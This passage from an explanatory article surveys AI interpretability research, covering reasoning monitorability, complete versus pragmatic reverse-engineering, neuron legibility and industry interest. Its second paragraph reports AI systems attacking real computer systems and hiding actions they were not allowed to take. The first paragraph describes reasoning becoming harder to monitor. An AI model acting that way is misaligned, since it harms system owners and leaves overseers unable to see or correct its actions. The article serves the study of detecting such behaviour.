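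One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the method DeepMind's team used on Gemini. If the cause of a behaviour no longer appears in the written reasoning, an investigator has to look for it in the network's internal activity.

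Lindsey also points out that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out what led to each incident and explain it publicly, which may depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted. A verbalizer or a small attribution graph can help show this even if most of the model's codes have no labels. The team still does basic science because it also wants to predict how training will change a model's behaviour.

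### The case for a complete account

An incomplete catalogue of a model's codes can reveal one for deceiving the user, but it can't rule one out. If the catalogue covers 60% of the relevant concepts, deception may be among the other 40%. Researchers originally tried to reverse-engineer whole models partly because they hoped to rule out deception. Nanda now considers that aim too narrow, because interpretability can also help researchers find out why a model did something suspicious.

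*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that proxy tasks will favour the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than prompting or ordinary training, but the tests compare these methods directly. Researchers will then keep the methods that score well, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. It would welcome a complicated method that did better on such tests, including one that came from full reverse-engineering.

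The most optimistic case for scaling relies on explaining neurons instead of dictionary features. If most neurons are legible, as Cammarata argues, the network's design fixes the number of units to explain, there is no reconstruction error, and nobody has to train a dictionary large enough to include rare concepts. Cammarata retrained an image network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 and found it broadly legible at every size. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version has different neurons for particular kinds. A rare concept would then share a neuron with related concepts until the network had room to separate them, so the neuron's label would become more specific as the model grew. Cammarata proposes that AI agents study neurons and circuits directly and run experiments to test each explanation.

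According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs, though at least some of the findings probably do. According to the same post, one motive for reverse-engineering networks was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. Even complete labels that researchers derive from ordinary text would have to hold in those situations too.
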